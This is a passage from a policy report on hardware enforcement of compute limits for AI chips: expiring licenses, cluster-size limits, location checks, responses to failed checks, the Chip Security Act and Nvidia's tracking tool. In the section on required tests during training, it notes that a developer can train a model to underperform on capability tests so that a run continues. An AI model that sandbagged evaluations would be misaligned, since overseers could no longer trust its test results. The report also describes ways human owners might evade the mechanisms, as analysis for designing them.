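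Petrie estimates that the random numbers for one renewal come to about 10 kilobytes per chip. At 16 bytes per number, that is enough for about 600 blocks, while 10,000 blocks would need 160 kilobytes. With 10,000 blocks on each of the 30,000 chips in the example, every renewal would involve 4.8 gigabytes of random numbers and 300 million separate licenses. Computers can handle that easily, but a company that keeps its data center disconnected to protect its models may be less comfortable with it, since stolen information is easy to hide in random-looking data.

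Petrie would mix several kinds of block on the same chip, so that one flaw could not defeat them all:

- Some blocks would replace the random number with the block's own identity and a count of burned fuses. Daily licenses over five years would take about 2,000 fuses per block, far more than the firmware design can expect to find on an existing chip.
- Others would share a secret key with the authorizer, in case quantum computers break the usual signatures.
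- A third kind would use no cryptography. The factory would store 10,000 secret bits in each block and give the authorizer a copy. Each request would name 50 positions, and a valid license would have to supply the bits at those positions.

The last kind reveals part of its secret with every license. After 100 licenses, an owner who saved them all could know up to 5,000 of the 10,000 bits. The owner would know about 25 of the 50 bits in a new request and have to guess the other 25, which have about 34 million possible combinations. If the block accepts one guess per second, trying them all takes about a year. Daily licenses would reveal nearly the whole secret within five years, so Petrie proposes monthly ones for these blocks.

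### Choosing between the two designs

| | Firmware license (2024) | Security blocks (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to deploy | Within a year, in the best case | Several years, with a new generation of chips |
| Chips already sold | Possible, if they have the necessary security features | Not possible |
| Loss of power | Unused allowance disappears, and the next start uses up another license | Unused allowance disappears, and every block needs a new license |
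| Stockpiling | An owner can save licenses for later | Each license fits only one request |
| Communication | Licenses can arrive in advance, in one direction | Every renewal and restart needs a request and a reply |

Petrie presented the firmware version as a stopgap. Regulators could set up the legal framework and the approval process with existing chips, and keep both when better hardware arrived. Both designs still require somebody to decide who receives a license, a question that Petrie left open.

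Stockpiling is the more serious weakness of the firmware version. An owner who expects the regulator to stop issuing licenses has a reason to save them. With ten unused 18-day licenses on each chip, the owner of the 30,000 chips could keep running them for another six months, almost twice as long as the example run takes. Petrie proposes making owners prove, through attestation, that their chips have used the earlier licenses before receiving more. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a clock that keeps calendar time, so that each license expires on a set date. Designers would then have to protect the clock as well, because an owner could try to slow it by changing its temperature or power supply.

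Security blocks solve most of this problem, since an owner cannot collect licenses for random numbers the blocks have not yet generated. But each new license adds to the chip's allowance, so an owner could build up a large allowance on a running chip by making several requests in a row, unless the authorizer refused requests that came too early. The authorizer would also need a way to tell which chip had sent a request, because a random number does not identify the chip.

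Security blocks depend more on a working connection than the firmware design does, because they require an exchange of messages. In the firmware design, a regulator who knows a chip's identity number can sign its licenses in advance. Petrie thinks owners could apply by email or through a web portal. Scher and Thiergart note that an owner could carry licenses into a disconnected data center on a physical drive. *The Open-Weight Paradox* also treats offline use as compatible with licensing, as long as a connection or delivery is occasionally available.

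If a storm cuts off a data center's electricity and outside connection, chips with saved firmware licenses can restart as soon as the power returns. Chips with security blocks restart with an allowance of zero and stay unusable until somebody carries their random numbers out and brings signed licenses back. Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, with satellite links or physical transport as a backup. Longer licenses would protect a chip that keeps running through a network failure, but not one that has lost power.

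A designer therefore cannot prevent stockpiling without making honest owners more dependent on the authorizer. In an agreement between rival states, saved licenses would let a cheater continue for months, but a state without them might fear that a rival could shut down its data centers by cutting a cable.

### Prototypes and products

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a manufacturer could build a proof of concept for the firmware license in three months and a more robust version in six. This looked easier than building Nvidia's mining limiter, because the firmware would not have to recognize any particular kind of work. More than two years later, no manufacturer has announced such a license for AI chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) states that current hardware has no offline licensing, and that nobody can add it to chips that lack certain firmware. In September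 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* still described the CNAS license as a proposal.

Intel already sells licenses that unlock certain processor features through Intel On Demand, which RAND's report cited as a precedent. It shows that a manufacturer can sell and check licenses on a commercial scale, but a paid feature does not attract the kind of attack that a state might mount to escape a treaty. Axios also reports on Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft, but it is software that blocks an AI agent's credentials and does not control chips.

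Some of the missing engineering has begun to appear in universities and online. Petrie and Peter Drotos have created a public repository for the architecture of the security blocks. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) cite the repository in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* when they discuss how long a chip takes to check a signed command. They expect this check to cause most of the delay between the command and the restriction, though the delay would be tiny compared with the length of an AI workload.

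The closest working prototype dates from November 2026. El-Hadedy (2026), in *WADJET*, built a gate that lets a processor start only those jobs that a separate authority has approved. It runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. Normally, the software writes a job's settings into the accelerator one at a time, and the accelerator runs whatever it finds. With the gate in between, a job goes through these steps:

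1. The authority encrypts the complete job together with a sequence number, using a secret key that it shares with the gate.
2. The software passes the encrypted job to the gate but cannot change it without detection.
3. The gate checks the whole job, and checks that its number is higher than that of any job it has accepted.
4. It marks the approval as used, and only then writes the settings into the accelerator.

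In tests with a small computer running a language model, the gate let through all 21,000 jobs that the authority had approved. It blocked all 14,700 jobs that El-Hadedy had changed or sent a second time. El-Hadedy also proved from the gate's design code that its release procedure works correctly for all possible inputs. The check added about ten microseconds to each job. One pass through the language model takes 210 jobs, so the check delayed each pass by about two milliseconds.

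The gate demonstrates several parts of a chip license in working hardware: a signed permission for one device, a number that prevents its reuse, and a lock that software cannot bypass. But each approval covers a single matrix multiplication rather than a period of time or an amount of work. A data center with 30,000 chips would need a constant stream of approvals, while Petrie's firmware license needs one approval per chip every few days or weeks.

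The prototype also has the memory problem that Petrie tried to solve with fuses. A reset erases the key and the record of used approvals, so El-Hadedy has to assume that untrusted software cannot trigger a reset. The tests did not cover physical attacks, which the shared key makes more dangerous than in Petrie's main design. Someone who extracted the key from the gate could approve any job. Reading the public key in one of Petrie's security blocks would let an attacker check licenses but not make them.

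## Building limits on cluster size, workload and location

An expiring license applies equally to forbidden runs and permitted work, so designers have also proposed triggers that depend on how or where the owner uses a chip, such as a limit on the number of chips that can work together. These triggers are more selective than a license, but each one blocks some work that a cap of 10^26 FLOP would allow.

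### Limits on cluster size

A large training run depends on fast links between chips. Developers usually put copies of the model on many groups of chips and give each group different data. After every training step, the groups exchange gradients, the corrections to the weights that each has calculated, to keep the copies identical. Every weight has its own gradient, so each exchange is about as large as the model. Running a finished model requires much less traffic, because only its inputs and answers have to travel.

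In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed a design called a fixed set, which uses this difference. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, each chip exchanges data at full speed only with the other chips in its pod. A slow link connects the pod to everything else. The chips check for altered firmware and additional chips, and shut down if they find either.

Scher and Thiergart calculated how slow the outside link would have to be, for a version that puts the limit in the networking equipment. Their example is a pod of 128 H100s working on Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024:

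- **Training:** The model has 405 billion weights, so one set of gradients takes up about 810 gigabytes. A training step lasted 6.2 seconds, which means that each pod would have to send and receive about 131 gigabytes per second.
- **Answering questions in text:** The pod can read about 40,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. That requires only 85 kilobytes per second.

Ordinary training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as text. Developers can narrow the gap by exchanging gradients less often and compressing them. Scher and Thiergart assume a hundredfold saving from each method, based on experiments with much smaller models, and acknowledge that combining the two figures gives only a rough estimate. Each pod would then send 8.1 gigabytes about every ten minutes. Scher and Thiergart suggest a limit of 1 megabit per second, which is enough for text. At that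 speed, sending 8.1 gigabytes would take 18 hours.

Under this limit, the 30,000 chips in the example would form 234 pods. A single pod would take about 62 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the limit would enforce the cap without counting operations. But it would also block a permitted run of 10^25 FLOP, which would take one pod six years. Larger pods would allow more of these runs, but would also make it more practical to reach the cap.

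The limit would hinder other permitted work too. Loading Llama into a pod would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would add a physical switch that restores full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. Images, audio and video might not fit through the slow link, so they suggest restricting many pods to text and supervising the others more closely. A scientific simulation that needs thousands of connected chips would require an exemption.

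Splitting a model by layers across pods is harder to block than copying it, because the pods exchange only intermediate results. But Scher and Thiergart found that 128 pods working this way would process about 1,250 tokens per second, some 2,000 times slower than Llama's actual training. They see a larger problem if developers spend most of a run's computation on generating training text with existing models. Each pod could generate text separately and send it over the slow link, so the limit would hardly affect that part of the run.

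If the chips themselves enforce the limit, a fixed set needs a secure way to admit replacements, because chips in large clusters fail regularly. O'Gara and colleagues describe an adjustable cap as an alternative. Each chip checks the identities of its partners and accepts only a certain number, which a regulator could raise or lower. However, a chip with 127 partners may belong to a cluster larger than 128, because its partners may have other partners that it cannot detect.

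Petrie and Aarne propose using encryption to control the whole cluster:

1. The owner declares which chips will send data to which others.
2. Each chip's guarantee processor asks an outside authority to approve its list of recipients. The authority can also set a time limit or a maximum bandwidth.
3. If the authority approves, it sends back a certificate and the recipients' public keys.
4. The processor creates a random key for its outgoing data and sends it, in encrypted form, to the approved recipients.
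5. The chips encrypt everything they exchange, so a chip without the right key cannot use the data.

In this version, the authority sees the complete cluster. In a decentralized version, the processors look up the public keys in a local table, and nobody has to report the cluster. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links would take the equivalent of about 3 percent of the chip's computing power. The H100 already has encryption circuits for its slower connection to the host computer.

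Limits outside the chip are closer to use than limits inside it, as Ansari's ratings also indicate. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that the networking version would take less than two years to develop. It would need cameras and inspectors, and perhaps a metal cage around each pod to block hidden radios, since a link as fast as a 5G phone's could carry about 500 times the permitted traffic. Past US export controls are a warning because, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, they relied too heavily on the speed of the links between chips. Manufacturers could understate that speed or let customers change it later.

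### Rules on a guarantee processor

A ruleset can be more precise than a cluster limit if the guarantee processor controls the AI chip's connection to the outside world. In this arrangement, which Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, all data and instructions must pass through the guarantee processor or through a buffer that it can read. The guarantee processor can then enforce a rule without relying on the AI chip's internal workings.

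The easiest place for an interlock may be the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data center. Amazon already uses such cards as security barriers between customers. The card also handles far less data than the connections closer to the chip. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its memory, but only 128 gigabytes per second over the route to the wider network. However, a network card cannot directly monitor everything that happens inside the server.

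To enforce the example cap, each guarantee processor would read the run's total so far from the receipts and estimate how many operations the next instructions would add. If the new total would exceed 10^26, the processor would withhold the instructions or refuse to release the result.

The processors would need to check only once per training step. If a step lasts six seconds, the 30,000 chips perform about 7 × 10^19 FLOP in that time, less than a millionth of the cap, so this would be accurate enough. The rule would stop only the run that had reached the cap, and the owner could use the same chips for something else.

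A program can apply this rule only if somebody has defined a training run exactly. Suppose a developer trains eight models on different subjects, each with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and adds a small program that sends every question to the most suitable one. Each model is below the cap, but the whole system has used 7.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Petrie and colleagues concede that the chips could not easily recognize the eight models as parts of one system. They expect a system made of smaller models to perform worse than one large model, so the cap would still have some effect. They also suggest that developers report basic facts about their runs, so that a regulator could look for many similar runs happening at the same time.

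Rules about how a developer trains a model are harder to enforce, because the processor must identify what the chip is calculating. In one approach, the developer declares every operation and the data it uses, and the processor repeats a random sample to check the declaration. If the declaration comes before the run, the processor can reject a forbidden job before it starts. But in some models the next calculation depends on the data, so nobody can list every step in advance. Also, no program can determine how every possible program will behave. The processor can avoid both problems by checking operations as they happen, but it may then detect a violation only halfway through a run.

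Alternatively, the chips could accept commands only from an approved software library that has no functions for forbidden operations. This would prevent false alarms because developers could not write a forbidden job, but it would also stop them from using harmless new methods that the library does not yet support.

Petrie and Aarne estimated in April 2025 that basic checks, such as counting operations or linked chips, would take about four person-years to develop once the processors could produce reliable records of their work. Those records would need a language for describing operations and a system for checking them, which would take about 20 person-years. More complex rules, such as a ban on a particular training method, would take ten or more person-years. If the hardware proved easy to add to existing data centers, deployment could follow in two to four years.

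### Required tests during training

The number of operations is only an approximate measure of what a model can do. Petrie and colleagues describe a rule under which the chips would interrupt a run at regular intervals and test the model itself on a standard set of tasks. The chips would not resume the run if the developer skipped the test or if the model scored above a limit for some dangerous ability. They could hide the model from the test's designers and the test from the developer, and reveal only the result. Engineers have built a prototype of this kind of private testing with existing secure hardware, though without the automatic stop.

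The chip can verify that the test took place and what the model scored, but a low score does not prove that the model lacks the ability, because a developer who wants to continue can train the model to do badly. Keeping the questions secret makes this harder, but the developer may still guess what kind to expect. The guarantee processors could check the record of the run for signs of such training, but Petrie and colleagues consider this very difficult to do without revealing the developer's methods.

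Whoever writes the test also has to decide in advance which abilities are dangerous, and Petrie and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a complete list. A long list, however, can block legitimate models. A test of knowledge about viruses might stop a model intended for vaccine research because it would score much like one intended for weapons.

A model that passes the test can also become more capable later. If the owner can move the weights to chips without guarantee processors, further training there could take the model past the limit. Petrie and colleagues think the gain would probably be no larger than that from a tenfold increase in computation, and they recommend conservative thresholds for models that may be moved to such chips. Because of these problems, a required test would be more useful alongside the cap than in place of it.

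### Approving individual jobs

The parties could let people judge each job before it runs instead of writing a rule for every kind of work. The chips would start a job only if it carried an authority's signature, and any change to the job would make the signature invalid. El-Hadedy's gate, which admits only approved multiplications, demonstrates the basic check in hardware. For a training run, deciding what to sign is the harder task, and the decision depends on how much the developer reveals.

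| What the signer sees | What the signer can judge | What the signer still cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| The list of chips and their connections | The size of the cluster | What the chips will calculate |
| The planned operations | The size of the run and the structure of the model | What the data contains |
| The code and the training data | The training method and whether the data covers dangerous subjects | What the finished model will be able to do |
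| Test results from the finished model | The abilities that the tests measure | Abilities that the tests miss, and how people will use the model |

A signer who sees only the first row can approve a job quickly and learns few secrets, but that approval adds little to a cluster limit. Disclosing the third row would give a rival state the information that AI companies guard most closely. Petrie and Aarne warn that even with full access, skilled engineers might need a long time to rule out that a job was designed to mislead them. They suggest that an AI model could review the job on secure hardware and report only its conclusion, though both sides would then have to trust the model's judgment.

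Technical work on monitoring sometimes leaves open which workloads a regulator should allow. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording the traffic into and out of a cluster as evidence of what the chips did, but expressly does not address that question. Under a signature system, somebody must answer it before the chips can do any work.

Approval would particularly burden research, because a developer who corrected an error in the code or tried a different setting would have created a new job and would have to wait for a new signature. Routine work is easier to approve. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could permanently sign common scientific simulations and popular models, together with the models' safeguards. Most chips that only run finished models would then never need an operating license. But the authorities could not withdraw a permanent signature if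 someone later found a dangerous use for the model.

Scher and Thiergart describe a system for approving questions before a finished model processes them. One country would write a program to classify the questions, and the other would run it in its own data centers. The program would return only "permitted" or "not permitted", and the chips would process a batch of questions only after the program had permitted it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the system would add less than 10 percent to the cost of running the model and take one or two years to develop. The program could miss many forbidden questions and still be useful, because a serious violation would probably involve a large number of them.

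The wording of the rule would determine how much harmless work the program blocked. As Scher and Thiergart point out, a ban on all questions about cybersecurity is easier to enforce than a ban on questions that help an attacker. But the broader ban would also stop people from asking how to protect their computers. When the program rejected a question, human inspectors might have to read it, even if it contained commercial or military secrets.

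Some of the software for job approval already exists. Chips with secure computing modes can prove which program they ran, so two parties could agree on a program and check that the chips used it. Petrie and Aarne note that this does not stop the owner from running something else outside the secure mode. They suggest combining these proofs with expiring licenses, so a chip would receive its next license only if auditors had seen evidence of approved work.

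### Limits on location

A treaty might allow large training runs only in declared data centers, or bar certain countries from using advanced chips. The chips would then need a reliable way to determine their location. GPS is a poor choice. As AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, attackers can fake its signals, which often do not reach inside data centers.

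Most proposals measure time instead. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the landmark times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in fiber, so a signal that returns through fiber after 10 milliseconds has covered at most about 2,000 kilometers, and the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away. Several landmarks can narrow down the location, because the chip must lie within the distance calculated for each one.

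Network delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never closer. If congestion stretches the reply to 25 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 2,500 kilometers, and that area might include a forbidden country. A location limit would then restrict a chip that had never moved. Repeating the measurement and using the fastest reply reduces these false alarms.

This protection depends on how the landmark converts time into distance. Radio signals travel through the air at about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip with a direct radio link could be 1,500 kilometers away and still reply within 10 milliseconds. A cautious designer would use that speed in the calculation. Some systems instead rely on typical internet delays, which are longer because data takes indirect routes. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner could deceive those systems by renting a faster private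 connection.

An owner who extracted a chip's secret key could also leave a second device near the landmark to answer in the chip's place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognizing each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a key. They identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

Location measurements can be precise. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test with 169 internet measuring stations and a server containing Nvidia's B200, a newer chip than the H100. The stations placed the server within 44 kilometers of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 false locations. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, says working prototypes exist on H100s.

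*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the cost feasible but "non-trivial". It found significant shortcomings in timing checks but still recommended them, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results.

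CSET assessed location checks as a source of leads for investigators. An automatic limit would need to be more reliable, because a false alarm would stop a data center rather than prompt an inspection. Chips near a border would be at particular risk of false alarms, because small errors could place them on the wrong side. Data centers that stay off the internet for security would need their own landmark on the premises or an exemption. A location limit also doesn't measure the size of a run, so it could support the cap only alongside another mechanism.

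### Who controls the landmarks

Whoever runs the landmark servers decides in practice which locations are allowed. If a chip must receive signals from a landmark server to keep working, the operator can exclude a whole region by switching off the servers near it. If the chips identify themselves, the operator can also ignore the signals from a single chip. The operator can then use a location limit to shut off one owner's chips, which is why Petrie and colleagues classify it as a discretionary mechanism.

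One suggestion is to reverse the exchange between the chip and the landmark. The chip would send the landmark an anonymous signal and estimate its own location from the reply time. The landmark's operator could not single out a chip without knowing which signals came from it. But the operator could refuse to answer any anonymous signals, and anonymity would not protect a region whose nearby landmarks had stopped replying.

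Petrie and colleagues therefore also propose that chips trust landmarks from several states. The designer must decide how many must agree. If any one state's landmark is enough, no government can disable a chip alone, but a government could falsely vouch for chips that its own companies had moved. If every state's landmark must agree, each government can disable any chip. Requiring two out of three would prevent both abuses as long as no two governments worked together. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a timing method that still gives usable results when some landmarks are dishonest, but the honest ones must be close enough to the chip for their measurements to be useful. If all the landmarks near a data center belong to one government, landmarks on another continent cannot replace them.

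## Deciding what a failed check should cause

A chip that gets no reply from a landmark may be in a forbidden country, or somebody may have cut a cable. The failed check shows only that the chip could not prove it was in an allowed place. Other checks give firmer evidence. For example, if the receipts for a run add up to 10^26 FLOP, the run has reached the cap. A designer has to choose a response to each kind of failure, ranging in severity from sending a report to destroying the chip.

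### From a report to a destroyed chip

| Response | Can anyone undo it? | How fast does it limit the run? | Who finds that the owner broke a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to an authority | Yes, because the chip keeps working | Only when people act on the report | The authority, before any restriction |
| Slow the chip down | Yes, with a new license or a signed instruction | At once, though some work continues | The chip if a count triggers it, or an authority that refuses a license |
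| Block one run | Yes, and the owner can start other work at once | Before the next training step | The chip, under a rule that people wrote earlier |
| Fall back to a baseline ruleset | Yes, with a new license or ruleset | When the old one expires | The authority if it refused a renewal, otherwise nobody |
| Lock until relicensed | Yes, with a new license | When the old license expires | The authority if it refused a renewal, otherwise nobody |
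| Destroy the chip's keys | Perhaps, if the manufacturer can install new ones | Almost at once | A sensor |
| Destroy the chip | No | Almost at once | A sensor |

If a failed check only triggers a report, people decide what to do, but the run continues while they deliberate. If officials took 30 days to stop the example's 30,000 chips, the chips would perform another 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP and take the run almost a third past the cap.

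The effect of slowing a chip depends on how much speed remains. Nvidia's mining limiter aimed to halve the speed. At half speed, the 30,000 chips could perform another 10^26 FLOP in a little over six months. At 1 percent of full speed, the level RAND outlined in 2024, they would need 26 years. For a large training run, a slowdown to 1 percent is almost the same as a lock, but the owner could still copy data off the chips and test whether the alarm was false.

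A lock stops every job on a chip, including those that nobody objects to. Petrie and colleagues describe a narrower version, in which a chip needs a license only for certain actions, such as very large training runs. An owner who lost this license could still use the chip for everything else.

With either version, a license can expire without anyone having decided against the owner. The chip cannot distinguish a refusal from a lost message. An authority that wants every restriction to follow from a human finding would need some other way to tell the owner and the public that it had refused.

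Petrie and colleagues reserve the destructive responses for tampering. If a sensor detects an attempt to open the enclosure, the device erases its secrets, including the key it uses to sign statements. The arithmetic circuits still work, but the chip can no longer prove its identity. The device could optionally also burn many tiny fuses to make the chip permanently useless. For early systems, they suggest the cruder method of erasing the code the chip needs to start.

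They would keep the tamper sensors and their response completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger the response remotely. If a signed command could destroy the chips, a stolen key or a faulty update could do the same. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, the example's 30,000 chips would cost $900 million.

Irreversible responses therefore make sense only for triggers that are almost never wrong, which rules out missed messages. A designer could also stage the milder responses. A chip that missed a location check might first send a report, then fall back to the baseline ruleset if two weeks passed without a successful check. This delay would give the owner time to repair a broken connection, but it would also give a smuggler two weeks before the chip fell back.

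### What a restricted chip may still do

Petrie and colleagues compare the baseline ruleset to a bill of rights. If an authority refuses to renew a license, the owner can still do any work the baseline allows. Without a baseline, the refusal can shut down the owner's entire data center, including chips that run a hospital's software. The same protection applies if the states that control the ruleset fail to agree on a new version before the old one expires.

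The baseline could always allow small clusters, either because they can't do anything very dangerous or because malicious users could easily find as much computing power on chips without the mechanism. In the second case, a restriction would mainly burden honest users. As with any limit on cluster size, the chips would have to check the cluster's outgoing bandwidth as well as the number of chips.

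Suppose the baseline allows the slowly linked 128-chip pods that Scher and Thiergart describe. Without a license, the owner of the 30,000 chips could still use nearly all the data center's computing power for small jobs, but could not combine it for a large run.

The baseline could also allow workloads that authorities have permanently signed, even in a large cluster where other work was forbidden. A company whose license had expired could then still answer its customers' questions with an approved model, but could not train the next one.

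The parties would have to decide who must sign these permissions. Petrie and colleagues warn that individual states could undermine the international rules if they could grant permissions to themselves. For example, a state might sign its own forbidden training run as safe. But if every state had to sign, any one of them could keep a rival's most useful model off the list.

Errors in the baseline are hard to repair because nothing forces an owner to install the correction. When an owner refuses an update to an ordinary ruleset, the old ruleset expires and the chip falls back to the baseline, but the baseline itself has no fallback. The designers could make the chip stop completely if its owner refuses a baseline update, but then whoever signs the updates could shut down any chip by withholding one, and the baseline would no longer protect anybody.

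This affects some errors more than others. Owners will gladly install a correction if the baseline wrongly blocks a harmless simulation, but they have a reason to refuse one if the baseline allows too much. Suppose a mistake in the code lets the 128-chip pods exchange data at full speed. The owner of the 30,000 chips could let the licenses expire, reconnect the pods and reach the cap in 96 days. The authority could not respond by refusing licenses, since the chips would no longer need them.

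A limit can also become too generous, even if the code has no mistakes, as developers learn to train more capable models with fewer operations. Designers therefore have good reason to keep the baseline short and its limits low. But the less the baseline allows, the more an owner depends on the licensing authority, and the baseline exists to reduce that dependence.

### The Chip Security Act

US legislators have so far stayed at the mild end of this range. Their main proposal, the Chip Security Act, is meant to catch smugglers and does not limit what anyone trains. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the revised version and compares it with the original.

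| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | Location verification | A mechanism in software, firmware or hardware, or a physical one such as periodic audits |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
| What exporters or others must report | Credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use | Any failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, including signs of tampering |
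| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due after one year | Due after two years |
| If the study favors them | The government must require them | The government may require them |

The Secretary of Commerce would choose among the mechanisms in the committee text, and Rehman notes that one would be enough. Newsroom America lists the choices as facility inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chips. A "chip security mechanism" could therefore be an auditor checking serial numbers against a list, which might require no new chip feature.

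Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could move chips before an audit. The schedule is also slow. After two years of study, the government could take two more to require stronger mechanisms, so they might not arrive until four years after enactment.

The reporting duty in the committee text covers missing evidence as well as evidence of wrongdoing. Missing evidence is common. CSIS points out that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that isn't reporting may simply be switched off. The text allows a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before a report is due. The report would then go to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, where officials could investigate. A false alarm would take up some of their time, but if the same failure automatically stopped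 the chip, the owner would lose the use of a working machine.

Neither version appears to require anyone to disable a chip. CSIS reads the 2025 bill as avoiding a mandatory kill switch and leaving throttling to the later study. The committee provisions that Rehman quotes require only verification and reports.

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to put the act and two other export-control measures into the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on December 3, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). He had not previously signaled support for the measures, according to the Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). As of December 4, Congress still had to release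 the combined bill and vote on it.

According to Faisal, the act directs the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the act, told the committee that exported chips "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

### Objections from the industry and from China

The Semiconductor Industry Association's doubts about feasibility, raised in March 2026, had some basis in the original deadline. Critics cited by CSIS say that major changes to a chip take two to three years, while the 2025 bill allowed six months. The committee text partly addresses this objection by doubling the time and requiring only techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law. That requirement also rules out any mechanism that needs a new generation of chips, at least at this first stage.

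Critics also argue that an owner could falsify a chip's location, and that a chip that regularly contacts an outside server gives hackers another way in. Even an accurate location is weak evidence of who is using a chip, since either an American university or a Chinese military contractor could be using one in Singapore.

Cost is a weaker objection. CSIS estimates that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million and that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, while designing a single advanced AI chip costs more than $500 million. Managing the reports and audits would add to the expense, but CSIS thinks chipmakers worry mainly about losing customers who no longer regard American chips as neutral equipment.

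That worry has a precedent. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency backed the Clipper chip, which would have given the government access to the encryption keys in consumer devices. European and Asian companies responded by advertising alternatives without such access, and American companies lost business.

More recently, in July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could be tracked or disabled remotely. Only weeks earlier, the US government had lifted a restriction on selling them.

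Nvidia denied that the chips contained any backdoor. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its chips have no kill switches and should not have any, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them.

China has continued to object. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) covered its reaction when US lawmakers moved to add the three measures to the defense bill. Those measures are American controls aimed largely at China, whereas the designers of guarantee processors want every major power to inspect the hardware and share control of its rules. That might make the hardware more acceptable to China. But the H20 dispute began with an allegation, and a government that fears a hidden off-switch would need strong proof that a chip designed to stop itself will stop only under the agreed conditions.

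### What Nvidia has accepted

Nvidia announced its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as optional software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers. On November 30, 2026, the company said it would make the tool mandatory for neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that BIS uses its records of their identity and location in audits. A hundred thousand chips would fill a little more than three data centers the size of the one in the example.

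*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes the stated purpose as "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion". Nvidia had opposed tighter controls, so the announcement was a change of direction. It came three days before the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate, where he acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

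Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave no starting date and did not say what would happen to a company that refused. A commercial penalty is one possibility. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners. Losing this status would give a company a reason to comply, but its chips would keep running.

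The tool relies on signed statements that, according to Voltgrid News, are available only from Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not from the older H100.

In September 2026, CSET compared several ways of checking location by their accuracy, their security, and whether someone else could verify and repeat the result. It preferred timing checks to inventory software, video inspections and chips sent in by mail. Physical inspections also did well, but timing checks become cheaper relative to them as the number of chips grows. But according to Voltgrid News, CSET estimates that timing checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighboring data centers apart.

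CSET expects location checks to make smuggling more expensive and produce leads. It recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS decides whether to mandate one. It would also make a single organization responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several sales. If each seller knew only its own customer, a chip could disappear between two resellers without either having to report it.

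That organization could be BIS, the chip designer or an independent company. CSET wants an independent company, certified by BIS, to run the servers. Nvidia, by contrast, both sells the chips and supplies the tool that checks on its customers, so it could lose sales if the tool exposed a large buyer as a smuggler.

Nvidia may be capable of more than it has publicly offered, if Representative Foster's account of its private assurances is right. In his November 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, he summed up the reaction of Nvidia's representatives as "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. The assurances also concern only tracking, so they are not evidence that Nvidia could build a reliable lock or would agree to build one.

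Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced AI chip, with a check before the chip could connect. Unlike the Chip Security Act, the bill would stop a chip from working normally without a valid license, and Congress would have to decide whether an unlicensed chip could still do anything at all.

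## Setting and revising the thresholds

The states that make an agreement would have to decide which chips must carry the enforcement mechanism, how much total computation a training run may use before those chips stop it, and who may change either decision later. The hardware does not determine whether 10^26 FLOP is the right limit for a run.

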